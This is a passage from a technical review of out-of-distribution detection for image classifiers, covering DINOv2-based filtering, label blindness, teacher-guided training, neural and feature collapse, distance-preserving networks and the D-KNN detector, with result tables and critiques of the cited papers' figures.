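| Satellite views | 48.4 | 49.6 | 31.3 | 1.5 |
| Food | 73.3 | 73.5 | 62.7 | 2.3 |
| Waste | 77.9 | 76.5 | 33.3 | 2.1 |
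| Kidney tissue | 92.6 | 92.2 | 31.6 | 0.4 |
| Yoga poses | 83.3 | 84.0 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Rocks | 77.3 | 75.1 | 61.8 | 52.5 |

DINOv2 learned from a very broad collection of images, so it may already have seen pictures like those in the unrelated collections. Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays to answer this objection, assuming that DINOv2's training included neither X-rays nor colon slides. With DINOv2 features alone, the false-alarm rate for X-rays is 0.1%, which supports their view that the network has learned general visual differences rather than just memorising familiar kinds of picture.

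Some of the reported numbers do not fit the method as the paper describes it. If the first stage rejects 1% of genuine images, the total false-alarm rate should be about 1% or higher, as the paper states, yet it is 0.2% for colon slides. The choice of second stage should also make little difference to images that the first stage has already rejected, but for the food classifier the rate is 2.3% with KNN as the second stage and 39.1% with the Mahalanobis distance. A plausible cause is the way the software merges the two stages into one score. The yes-or-no procedure may therefore perform somewhat differently from the figures in the tables.

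The filter also has to run a second network on every input and store a second set of features. DINOv2 produces 384 numbers per image here, so the roughly 47,000 colon slides used for training add about 18 million numbers, or 72 megabytes at four bytes each. For a hospital or a satellite operator, running the second network is probably a bigger burden than storing the features.

### Rocks and a kitchen counter

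On the Rock dataset, the filter lowers the false-alarm rate for unrelated images only from 61.8% to 52.5%. The dataset contains close-ups of minerals, but also landscapes with rock formations and a kitchen with a marble countertop, labelled as marble. These pictures lie far from the other training images in DINOv2's feature space, which raises the first-stage threshold to about 1.78, compared with 1.08 for food and 0.47 for colon slides.

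If these are squared distances between vectors of length one, which is what the Faiss library returns, they correspond to angles of about 84°, 63° and 40°. A threshold of 84° admits almost any image that has something in common with 50 of the rocks. The dataset is also small. Removing the held-out classes leaves about 1,250 training images, so the 12 or so most unusual ones determine the 99th percentile.

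DINOv2 features still separate rocks from unrelated images fairly well. Used alone, they catch 95% of the unrelated images at a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. But the filter is allowed to reject only 1% of the rocks, so it lets many unrelated images through to the second stage, where the classifier's features cannot tell them from rocks. Lowering the filter's threshold to the 98th percentile cuts the two-stage false-alarm rate from 52.5% to 27.9%, and raising the threshold to the 99.9th increases the rate to 60.1%, almost what it was without the filter.

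A stricter first stage rejects more genuine images, but it barely changed the averages for the other ten datasets, which were 2.2% at the 98th percentile and 2.5% at the 99th. At the 99.9th percentile the average was 7.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest checking whether a dataset with such outliers is single-domain. This is sensible, but someone with a working classifier may prefer to remove outliers such as the countertop.

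### Training without class labels

Class labels encourage a network to discard other information, but training without them can produce the opposite failure. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?*, by three of the same researchers, calls this label blindness and explains why it can happen. The theorem is nearly the same with the roles exchanged. Full compression discards the class features if they are independent of what the unlabelled training task needs.

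SimCLR trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. With photographs of faces, the shape of the head may be enough to match the copies, so the network may not learn to represent the expression. If the classes are expressions, a detector that uses these features will miss a new one. Heat maps of a SimCLR network showed no strong response around the eyebrows or mouth.

The paper introduced the adjacent OOD test to expose this problem, using seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. It held out a quarter of the classes, while the later experiments hold out a third. The table gives AUROC in per cent on the held-out classes. Rotation training teaches a network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. CLIPN compares images with text, and its row gives the best of three scores.

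| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| KNN on SimCLR features | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| KNN on rotation-trained features | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| CLIPN | 58.7 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

On faces and cars, the KNN detectors without labels perform close to chance. CLIPN does well on cars and food, probably because the captions it learned from often name car models and dishes. Captions for "angry" are less useful for faces because some describe things like a clenched fist.

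The first two rows differ in scoring method as well as training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of labels. A k-NN search on the labelled network's features would have been a better control. Still, with results near 50%, these searches were almost useless for detecting the held-out faces and cars. SimCLR features worked well when the OOD images came from a different dataset, so a benchmark made only of such images would have missed this failure.

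New classes that closely resemble the old ones are hard to rule out in practice. The paper gives the example of a collection of diseases, which cannot include diseases that appear after it is created. Ignoring labels is acceptable if treating a new class like a known one does no harm, as in a system meant to detect any disease at all. The problem also does not arise for a collection of Second World War aircraft, because no new types will appear.

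### Teacher-guided training

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues try to get the benefit of DINOv2 without running it on every input. Their method, teacher-guided training, uses DINOv2 as a fixed teacher while the classifier learns. It takes the teacher's vector for each training image, subtracts the average teacher vector, and removes the directions in which the class averages differ. The remainder, u(x), describes how images of the same class vary, for instance in staining or texture.

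A small additional network h tries to predict this remainder from the classifier's features z. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\bigl(1-\cos(h(z),u(x))\bigr)$$

where the first term is the usual cross-entropy loss and λ is 1 in the main experiments. If the prediction points in nearly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.8, the second term adds 0.2. To reduce it, the classifier has to keep information that its labels do not require. After training, the method discards both the teacher and the additional network, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

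Subtracting the average removes whatever all the training images share, so the teacher gives the classifier no direct signal that the images are colon slides. The gain must therefore be indirect. A network that keeps more detail about ordinary slides probably also responds more to inputs that are not slides.

The table compares ordinary training with teacher-guided training for the ResNet-50. The last two columns give KNN's false-alarm rate, in per cent, on unrelated images.

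| Training images | Rank, ordinary | Rank, guided | KNN, ordinary | KNN, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 5.2 | 12.1 | 13.26 | 2.25 |
| Satellite views | 8.1 | 15.9 | 31.37 | 4.73 |
| Clothing | 6.2 | 18.0 | 14.88 | 8.45 |
| Kidney tissue | 5.3 | 9.9 | 31.54 | 17.86 |
| Food | 65.3 | 117.1 | 62.75 | 50.50 |
| Yoga poses | 4.5 | 47.0 | 33.91 | 28.34 |
| Waste | 79.0 | 64.9 | 31.77 | 29.16 |
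| Rocks | 307.9 | 389.3 | 60.39 | 40.36 |

On average, the false-alarm rate falls by 12.27 points, from 34.98% to 22.71%. (The abstract gives 12.87, which does not match the tables.) Yang and colleagues say the improvement grows in proportion to the gain in effective rank, but these figures do not support this. For yoga poses, the effective rank rises tenfold and the false-alarm rate falls by less than six points, while for satellite views the rank doubles and the rate falls by almost 27 points.

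The two-stage filter is much better on most of these datasets. On food, its rate is 2.3%, compared with 50.50% for teacher-guided training. Teacher-guided training does better on rocks because it has no first-stage threshold for outliers to distort. On the other datasets, the main reason to prefer it is that it adds no computation when the classifier runs. It also raised classification accuracy by about 1.4 points on average, although accuracy on yoga poses fell by 4.1 points.

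In a test on satellite views, the strength of the teacher's influence, λ, had little effect on KNN. The false-alarm rate on unrelated images stayed between 4.8% and 8.5% for λ between 0.5 and 2. The choice of classifier mattered more. When the classifier was itself a DINOv2 network, the teacher lowered the average rate only from 31.87% to 29.99%, perhaps because a teacher with the same initial weights adds little.

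For held-out classes, teacher-guided training lowers KNN's average false-alarm rate on the ResNet-50 only from 70.28% to 68.39%. When the detector is set to catch 95% of images from held-out classes, it still rejects about two thirds of the images that the classifier was built to recognise. Yang and colleagues call this part of the problem largely unsolved and attribute it to held-out classes that look like the classes used in training.

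## Training choices that merge or separate features

Teacher-guided training keeps a classifier from discarding information by giving it something extra to predict. An older approach limits how much a network can shrink the distance between two inputs, so that different inputs cannot end up with the same features. Other researchers deliberately pack the features of each class together. This is compatible with keeping different inputs apart, because "collapse" has two meanings in this literature.

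### Neural collapse and feature collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that continue to train after they already classify every training image correctly. In this late phase they found four changes, which they call neural collapse:

- The features of each class's training images gather at the class mean.
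- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out at equal angles.
- The weight vector of each class in the output layer points in the same direction as its centred class mean.
- Choosing the largest logit becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) state that with C classes, the cosine between any two centred class means approaches −1/(C − 1) during training. For ten classes, the limit is −1/9, or about 96°, the largest angle possible between ten equally spaced directions.

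Complete neural collapse would make the k-NN search redundant. The features of all 5,000 stored truck images would sit at one point, so the distance to the 50th neighbour would equal the distance to the nearest class mean.

Neural collapse draws images of the same class together in feature space, such as trucks with other trucks, which the classifier is supposed to treat alike. Feature collapse places an out-of-distribution image, such as a dog, among the trucks. Either can happen without the other. If every class has shrunk to a point, a distance score easily catches a dog that lands halfway between two of them, but no score computed from the features can catch one that lands on the truck point.

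Neural collapse also describes training images only. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it fails to carry over to test images for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This matters because a detector's threshold depends on ID images from outside the training set. If the features of training trucks lie within 0.01 of each other but those of new trucks land 0.2 away, the threshold has to allow for 0.2, however tightly the stored features cluster.

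### Bounding how far features can move

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, tried to rule out feature collapse through the design of the network. For any two inputs they want the distance between the features to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

$$K_L\,d_I(x_1,x_2)\ \le\ d_F\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\ \le\ K_U\,d_I(x_1,x_2)$$

Here d_I is a distance between inputs and d_F is a distance between features. With K_L = 0.5 and K_U = 2, two images 4 apart must have features between 2 and 8 apart. The lower bound prevents different images from having identical features. The upper bound prevents tiny changes to an image from moving its features far, which would hurt classification.

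Two ingredients push a network towards these bounds. A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x) instead of g(x) alone. Spectral normalisation scales down the weights of a layer whenever they could stretch a vector by more than a chosen factor. If g can stretch distances by at most α, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-\alpha)\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\ \le\ \lVert (x_1+g(x_1))-(x_2+g(x_2))\rVert\ \le\ (1+\alpha)\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

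With α = 0.5, one block can leave two inputs that were 4 apart anywhere from 2 to 6 apart. After the eight blocks of a ResNet-18, they could be anywhere from 0.016 to 103 apart.

The lower bound also needs α to be below 1. If α can reach 1, the block may compute g(x) = −x and erase its input. In one experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a limit of 3 for each convolution. That limit doesn't guarantee a lower bound, so their network is encouraged but not forced to preserve distance.

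They made two smaller changes for the same purpose. Where a ResNet halves the resolution, its shortcut normally uses only the top-left value of each two-by-two patch, so they averaged all four values instead. They also replaced the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that multiplies them by 0.01.

After ordinary training, the method fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and scores a new image by its total density under all the Gaussians. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, it gives each class its own covariance matrix.

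### The histogram test

To check for feature collapse, Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on MNIST digits mixed with an equal number of ambiguous ones, such as a blend of two digits. The OOD images were Fashion-MNIST clothing. They then plotted separate histograms of feature density for the ID and OOD images.

If a shirt had exactly the same features as a digit, the two would have the same density, and the histograms would overlap. Histograms that don't overlap therefore rule out collapse for the images tested. Overlapping histograms don't prove collapse, according to a footnote in the paper, because different features can have the same density. In one dimension, for example, features of −1 and 1 have the same density under a Gaussian centred on 0.

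| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy (%) | AUROC, feature density (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.23 | 71.41 |
| VGG-16 | 84.04 | 89.01 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.01 | 99.91 |

Softmax entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. It does about equally well on all three networks, while feature density does much better on the last. Mukhoti and colleagues see no overlap in that network's histograms, although an AUROC of 99.91% means that about one pair in 1,100 is in the wrong order. The test is sound, but clothing is easy to tell from digits, so passing it is little evidence that a method can detect OOD images that resemble the training data.

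*Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks that perform equally well on a toy example with two crescent-shaped classes, and notes that test accuracy alone could not reveal feature collapse.

### Which ingredient helps

In the paper's comparisons, most of the improvement comes from the network's design. The table shows the AUROC (%) of feature density after training on CIFAR-10. The Wide-ResNet has residual connections, unlike VGG-16.

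| Network | Spectral normalisation | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | no | 89.25 | 86.55 | 86.78 |
| VGG-16 | yes | 89.62 | 86.37 | 86.63 |
| Wide-ResNet | no | 96.08 | 90.94 | 90.62 |
| Wide-ResNet | yes | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |

On CIFAR-100 images, spectral normalisation added 0.4 points to the Wide-ResNet and nothing to VGG-16. The gain was larger with CIFAR-100 as the training set and Tiny ImageNet as OOD, where AUROC rose from 78.13% to 83.13%.

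Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections account for the gap between the two networks because they keep features sensitive to the input. But the Wide-ResNet is also a better classifier, with 96.0% accuracy against 93.6%. Switching to it raised the AUROC of softmax entropy on CIFAR-100 images by 6.9 points, more than the 4.4 points that feature density gained. Most of the improvement may therefore come from a generally better network rather than from preserving distance.

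The method performed poorly on ImageNet in absolute terms. The OOD set was ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar objects chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. With a ResNet-50, feature density reached an AUROC of 59.44%, while softmax entropy was at chance, with 50.65%.

### What a lower bound on distance can promise

In the mushroom example, let K_L = 0.5 and K_U = 2. If a poisonous mushroom and an edible one have exactly the same shape but colour values that differ by 3, their features must be at least 1.5 apart, so the network can no longer discard colour.

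A nearest-neighbour search would still miss the poisonous species. An edible mushroom is about 75 from its nearest training example in pixel distance, almost entirely because of random differences in shape. The bounds therefore allow its nearest neighbour in feature space to be anywhere from 37.5 to 150 away. The poisonous mushroom's pixel distance is 75.06, so its range is almost the same. The bounds guarantee that information about colour survives, but they give it no more weight than it had in the pixels, and pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows.

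*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced the related SNGP method, argues that bounds on how much features change with the input usually lead a network to preserve meaningful distances instead of pixel distances, because the upper bound stops features from reacting strongly to meaningless pixel changes. That seems too optimistic, because the same upper bound applies to meaningful changes. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) point out that the constraint requires a fixed distance between inputs, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data, and that spectral normalisation corresponds to Euclidean distance.

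A ResNet-18 maps 3,072 pixel values to 512 features, and any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs the same features. K_L therefore cannot be positive over the whole pixel space. It could be positive on a smaller set, and the SNGP paper notes that a network can approximately preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension. Low estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension make this plausible for images like the training data. But a detector needs the guarantee for OOD images, which may lie outside that set.

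Another objection is that the usual constraints make collapse worse. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) cites a theorem that, for normally distributed inputs, the less a function can stretch distances, the more tightly its values concentrate around their average. This is correct for absolute distances, but halving every feature halves ID and OOD distances alike, so AUROC stays the same. A small upper bound on stretching does harm only if it shrinks the useful differences more than the others.

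### Later evaluations

Postels and colleagues tested several methods of this family, including Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, on image classification and on segmentation of street scenes. The methods detected OOD inputs well, but their uncertainty poorly predicted how often the classifier was wrong on gradually altered images. For some of the feature-regularisation techniques, performance was only weakly related to the strength of the regularisation.

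Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, confirmed that two-sided bounds reduce feature collapse and attributed most of the effect to residual connections. Detection improved on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a collection of tissue images.

The constraint also made classifiers less accurate on altered images of known classes. For example, a network trained on grey digits and forced to represent colour did worse on coloured digits. The constraint makes the network sensitive to colour whether or not colour matters, so the sensitivity that would help with a poisonous mushroom causes errors on digits.

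Training the network to reconstruct its input from its features worked even less well. Some features that did not help separate the classes still collapsed, and the small gains on MNIST did not extend to CIFAR-100.

Better pretraining helped more than any of these constraints. For a ResNet-50 classifying CIFAR-100, replacing CIFAR-100 pretraining with ImageNet pretraining raised the average detection score of one method from 81.7 to 90.2, and accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4%. Charpentier and colleagues averaged the detection scores over five OOD sets, mostly of house numbers, faces and tissue, so the result is weak evidence about near OOD.

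### The case against compact classes

Researchers also disagree about whether tightly clustered in-distribution (ID) features help detection. Sun and colleagues attribute their detector's success after contrastive training to tight, well-separated classes. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reaches the opposite conclusion about CenterLoss, a training loss term that penalises the squared distance between an image's features and a centre for its class.

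Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and took 128 features from the second of its four stages, which respond more to texture and colour, and 512 from the last. Another layer combined them into one 512-number vector. The detector scales this vector to length one and computes its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A small network then combines that distance with the vector's largest cosine similarity to a class mean and the softmax entropy.

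That small network learned from 5,000 SVHN images and 2,000 random-noise images as OOD examples. The test used other SVHN images, new noise images and 50 CIFAR-100 classes chosen because they have no close counterpart in CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a single training run of each version.

| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-100 subset | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two depths, with CenterLoss | 91.63 | 89.55 | 99.80 | 93.66 |
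| Two depths, without CenterLoss | 93.72 | 90.79 | 100.00 | 94.83 |
| Last stage only, with CenterLoss | 89.88 | 89.67 | 98.57 | 92.70 |
| Two depths, with CenterLoss, no SVHN examples | 92.22 | 89.14 | 99.97 | 93.77 |

CenterLoss raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5, and accuracy from 93.11% to 93.40%, but average AUROC was 1.17 points lower with it.

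The difference between training with and without CenterLoss is small compared with ordinary variation between runs. Five runs with CenterLoss averaged 93.37%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points and a best result of 94.48%. The single run without CenterLoss beat all five, but that would happen about one time in six even if CenterLoss made no difference.

The gain from using two depths is similar, and all of it comes from SVHN and noise. On the CIFAR-100 subset, the last stage alone did as well as the two depths together. Ray also writes that the SVHN examples are important for detecting SVHN, but in the table AUROC on SVHN is higher without them.

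Ray reports a lead of more than five points over the KNN detector, which averaged 89.67% on a network with only 87% accuracy. In the OpenOOD results that Liu and Qin reprint, KNN on a ResNet-18 with 95% accuracy reaches 92.7% on SVHN and 89.7% on the whole of CIFAR-100. These results are close to those of Ray's best version, and KNN achieves them without any OOD examples.

### Whether both sides mean the same thing

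"Compact" could mean that the features of a class have a small spread, or that the spread is small relative to the distance between classes. CenterLoss directly reduces only the spread, whereas the contrastive loss used in the 2022 experiments also pushes classes apart. But Ray's features became more compact in the relative sense too, so the choice of definition cannot explain the disagreement.

The choice of score is a more likely explanation. Ray suggests that compact classes make the covariance matrix harder to invert reliably. Suppose an ordinary truck deviates from its class mean by 0.05 in some direction. If the training features have a variance of 0.01 in that direction, the deviation adds 0.25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If training has reduced the variance to 0.0001 but new trucks still deviate by 0.05, the deviation adds 25. A k-NN search measures the same 0.05 in both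 cases. Ray did not compare k-NN searches with and without CenterLoss, so the study is weak evidence against compact features for the KNN detector.

Ray's other explanation is that tight clusters leave less room between classes to notice an OOD input. Whether they do depends on where training places the OOD features. If ID images lie within 0.3 of their neighbours and an OOD image lies 0.4 from its neighbours, the detector can separate them. Halving the ID distances makes this easier, unless training also moves the OOD image to within 0.1. A loss computed only on ID images controls the ID distances but has no direct influence on the OOD distance.

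### Collapse in one layer and variety in another

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG-17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They found that layers with stronger neural collapse, and so more compact classes, were better for detection but worse for learning new classes later.

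They therefore gave the two jobs to different layers. In the main part of the network, an extra loss rewards each image for being far from its nearest neighbour in the batch:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\ne n}\lVert \bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert_2$$

The vectors z̄ have length one, so the distance is the k-NN distance with k = 1. Moving a neighbour from 0.1 to 0.2 away lowers that image's loss from 2.30 to 1.61. If a class shrank to a point, the loss would grow without limit. Two layers with fixed weights that encourage neural collapse sit on top, followed by the classifier.

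With the Energy score, the collapsed layers had an average FPR95 of 65.10% over eight OOD datasets, compared with 94.92% for an ordinary VGG-17. The part of the network trained for varied features had a higher FPR95 than the collapsed layers, at 87.62%, but its features transferred better. A new classifier trained on them had an error rate of 41.85% on unfamiliar classes, compared with 66.36% for the collapsed layers.

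Tighter clusters did not always come with better detection in the comparison of different fixed layers. Lower numbers in the table's middle columns mean stronger collapse.

| Fixed layers | Spread within classes | Unevenness of class means | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.393 | 0.490 | 65.10 |
| One layer | 0.375 | 0.649 | 87.37 |
| Two wider layers | 0.320 | 0.667 | 69.73 |

The best detector had the loosest classes and the most evenly spaced means, so the arrangement of the classes may matter as much as their tightness, though three networks are too few to establish that. A result from a small vision transformer also suggests this, since the method lowered its FPR95 from 90.17% to 83.16% even though the spread within its classes grew. None of these tests used a k-NN search.

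### A detector based on neural collapse

Liu and Qin use neural collapse to avoid storing training features. If each class gathers at its mean, and each mean lines up with a weight vector w_c, then the weights already show where ID features should lie. For an image with features h and predicted class c, their score is

$$S(x)=\cos(w_c,\,h-\mu_G)\,\lVert w_c\rVert_2+\alpha\lVert h\rVert_1$$

where μ_G is the mean of all training features and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in h. The first term rewards pointing in the direction of the predicted class. The second restores the length of the feature vector, which the KNN detector discards. With a weight vector of length 2, an image at 20° to it gets 1.88 from the first term and one at 60° gets 1.

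On the OpenOOD images for CIFAR-10, KNN still beats the new score, with an average AUROC of 92.2% against 90.5%. On ImageNet, the new score reaches about 89% and KNN 82.6%. Liu and Qin attribute the reversal to weaker clustering in the ImageNet network, which makes cluster-based methods less effective.

Adding the length term to KNN itself raised its ImageNet average from 82.4% to 85.4%. (The paper prints 86.37%, but its five results average 85.4%.) The researchers chose the best of four strengths for this term after seeing the results, so the gain is somewhat optimistic. It still suggests that normalisation, which helped so much in 2022, makes the search somewhat less effective on this network.

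### Training against collapse

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found another kind of collapse in LogitNorm, a training method that divides the logit vector by its length to curb overconfidence. LogitNorm squeezed the features into a few directions and drew them towards the origin, where OOD features already tend to gather under ordinary cross-entropy training. Their replacement divides the logits by the average distance from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others.

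Suppose the logits are 6, 3 and 0, and the distances to the two decision boundaries are 4 and 2. The average distance is 3, so the loss divides the logits by 3 and uses 2, 1 and 0. If the output layer's bias terms are zero, doubling the features doubles both the logits and the distances. The loss stays the same, so the network can no longer lower it just by producing longer feature vectors.

For the KNN detector on CIFAR-10, this loss reduced average FPR95 from 34.01% to 28.06% on near OOD and from 24.27% to 15.19% on far OOD, compared with ordinary cross-entropy. CIFAR-100 images remained the hardest to detect, with an FPR95 of 33.23%. These gains alone do not show how much preventing collapse contributed. On ImageNet, Ding and colleagues report results for MSP, whose AUROC rose from 85.23% to 93.19% on far OOD but only from 76.02% to 76.88% on near OOD.

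## Simple images, sensor noise and the use of other directions and layers

A detector can miss an unfamiliar image whose features differ from those of the training data if the distance gives that difference too little weight. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* that this happens with very simple images. They report that strong feature-based detectors recognise subtle new classes but miss handwritten digits and sensor noise, a pattern they call the simplicity paradox. For example, the KNN detector accepts 31.3% of MNIST digits on a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100.

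The penultimate features still contain the information that distinguishes these digits from ID images, since the Energy score uses the same features and accepts only 0.01% of the digits. By the bound on FPR95, at most about 0.01% of the digits can have features distributed like those of ID images, so nearly all of KNN's errors here must come from how it compares the features.

The paradox has weaker support. The seven OOD collections in the CIFAR experiments consist of digits, letters, house numbers, textures and scenes, so the experiments did not include subtle new classes. On this network, KNN also accepts 42.1% of SVHN images and 56.2% of one set of LSUN scenes, both higher than its rate for digits.

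### Directions in which the features barely vary

Peng and colleagues divide feature space into dominant directions, where the training features vary a lot, and residual directions, where they vary little. In the CIFAR-100 network, the dominant directions have 490 times as much variance as the residual directions combined. Neural collapse produces this imbalance by shrinking the variation within classes. They argue that the digits are missed because the dominant directions determine nearly all of a Euclidean distance, so a shift in the residual directions barely changes it.

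Suppose the training features have a standard deviation of 0.01 in one residual direction, and an OOD input lies five standard deviations from their mean, a shift of 0.05. This adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to its squared Euclidean distance from a training vector at the mean in that direction. A k-NN distance of 0.30 would then become √0.0925, or about 0.304. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared shift by the variance, 0.0001, so the same shift adds 25.

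Even an increase of 25 in the squared Mahalanobis distance may be too small to notice. With 512 normally distributed features, an ordinary image's squared distance to its class mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Shifting the input by the same amount in each of ten residual directions adds 250, or nearly eight standard deviations, but the k-NN distance still rises only to 0.339.

The Mahalanobis distance is less sensitive than the k-NN distance in a dominant direction. If the standard deviation in that direction is 0.2 and the input lies one standard deviation from the mean, the k-NN distance rises from 0.30 to 0.36, while the squared Mahalanobis distance rises by only 1.

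### When the Mahalanobis distance does better

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, separate the score into two factors:

$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)=\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

The first is the squared Euclidean distance from the class mean. The second, called stretch, depends on each direction's share pᵢ of that squared distance and on the training variance λᵢ in that direction.

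The stretch factor helps when OOD images deviate more in low-variance directions than new ID images do. Otherwise it mainly adds noise. This fits the mixed results of the Mahalanobis distance, which was much better than KNN at detecting unrelated images with the kidney-tissue classifier but much worse on LSUN and Places365 in the 2022 CIFAR-10 test.

Janiak and colleagues tested which directions matter by recomputing the score using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, the low-variance directions provided most of the detection performance. Some networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. A rule that always favoured one group would therefore fail on some networks.

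They also compared complete detectors on 21 transformers, with ImageNet as the ID data and five OOD collections. The plain Mahalanobis distance had a lower average FPR95 than KNN on 16 networks and a higher one on five. Its largest advantage was on a vision transformer (35.7% against 47.7%), and its largest deficit was on a BEiT v2 network (43.6% against 35.1%). After they scaled the features to length one, the Mahalanobis distance beat KNN on all 21 networks, and its FPR95 on the BEiT v2 network fell to 29.8%. Differences in feature length therefore explain much of the apparent failure of the Mahalanobis weighting.

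Feature vectors can also be partly normalised. Janiak and colleagues divide each vector by its length raised to a power β, so β = 0 leaves it unchanged, β = 1 gives it length one, and β = 0.5 changes lengths of 4 and 16 to 2 and 4. They choose β for each network from two properties of the ID features, the local number of dimensions and how steeply the variances within classes fall off. This lowered average FPR95 from 40.4% with unscaled features to 37.2%, compared with 37.6% for full normalisation.

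### Searching the two groups of directions separately

The detector that Peng and colleagues propose, D-KNN, keeps the nearest-neighbour search but runs it twice. The preparation uses only the training images.

1. Scale every training feature vector to length one and compute the mean vector.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the dominant directions. For CIFAR-10 these are the top nine, one fewer than the number of classes. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they are as many as it takes to cover 95% of the variance.
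3. Subtract the mean from each vector and split the result into a dominant part and a residual part.
4. Add the mean back to each part, scale both to length one, and store them in two separate collections.
5. Within each collection, compute every vector's k-NN distance to the others, and record the average and standard deviation of these distances.

A new image goes through the same split. The detector finds the image's k-NN distance in each collection, subtracts that collection's average and divides by its standard deviation. The final score is the mean of the two results.

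Suppose the dominant distances average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the residual distances average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.002. A digit with distances of 0.31 and 0.032 scores 0.2 in the dominant search and 6 in the residual search, for a final score of 3.1. If a single search found the same neighbours, the digit's distance would be about 0.312 and a typical training image's would be 0.301, only about a fifth of a standard deviation apart.

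D-KNN is a compromise between Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance. It rescales the residual directions as a group, so it does not give the greatest weight to the individual directions with the least variance.

The table shows FPR95 in per cent. The averages cover seven OOD collections in each case.

| Training set and network | OOD images | Energy | Mahalanobis | KNN | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
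| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | MNIST | 0.1 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | average | 23.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | MNIST | 0.01 | 100.0 | 31.3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | average | 50.6 | 72.1 | 36.8 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | MNIST | 62.9 | 98.6 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | average | 68.3 | 62.3 | 23.4 | 17.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | MNIST | 19.1 | 100.0 | 83.5 | 54.9 |
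| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | average | 61.1 | 90.5 | 68.5 | 62.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | average | 64.1 | 79.7 | 57.1 | 54.6 |

D-KNN has a lower average than KNN in all five settings, and it improves the result on digits from 31.3% to 2.3%. But how well each method detects digits depends on the network. On DenseNet-101, KNN already catches nearly all of them, and D-KNN does slightly worse. On ResNet-18, D-KNN still accepts more than half of them.

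D-KNN's advantage over other detectors is also smaller than Peng and colleagues suggest. They name Energy as the best competitor on CIFAR-10, but in their table ViM has an average FPR95 of 18.4%, less than a percentage point higher than D-KNN's. On ImageNet, ReAct's average of 53.6% is slightly lower than D-KNN's. Splitting the search there lowered FPR95 on iNaturalist from 62.6% to 47.0% but raised it on ImageNet-O from 64.9% to 74.5%.

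The proposed cause does not explain all the results in the table. If the digits stood out only in low-variance directions, the Mahalanobis distance should detect them, yet on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet it accepts every one. Feature length may be part of the explanation. Energy depends strongly on length, which KNN discards, and Energy separates these digits almost perfectly. If digits produce short vectors on this network, D-KNN could detect them indirectly, because scaling to length one can enlarge their residual part relative to that of longer vectors. For example, a vector with a dominant part of length 10 and a residual part of length 1 has a residual part of 0.10 after scaling. If the dominant part has length 3 and the residual part is unchanged, the scaled residual part is 0.32. Peng and colleagues do not report feature lengths, so this remains a conjecture.

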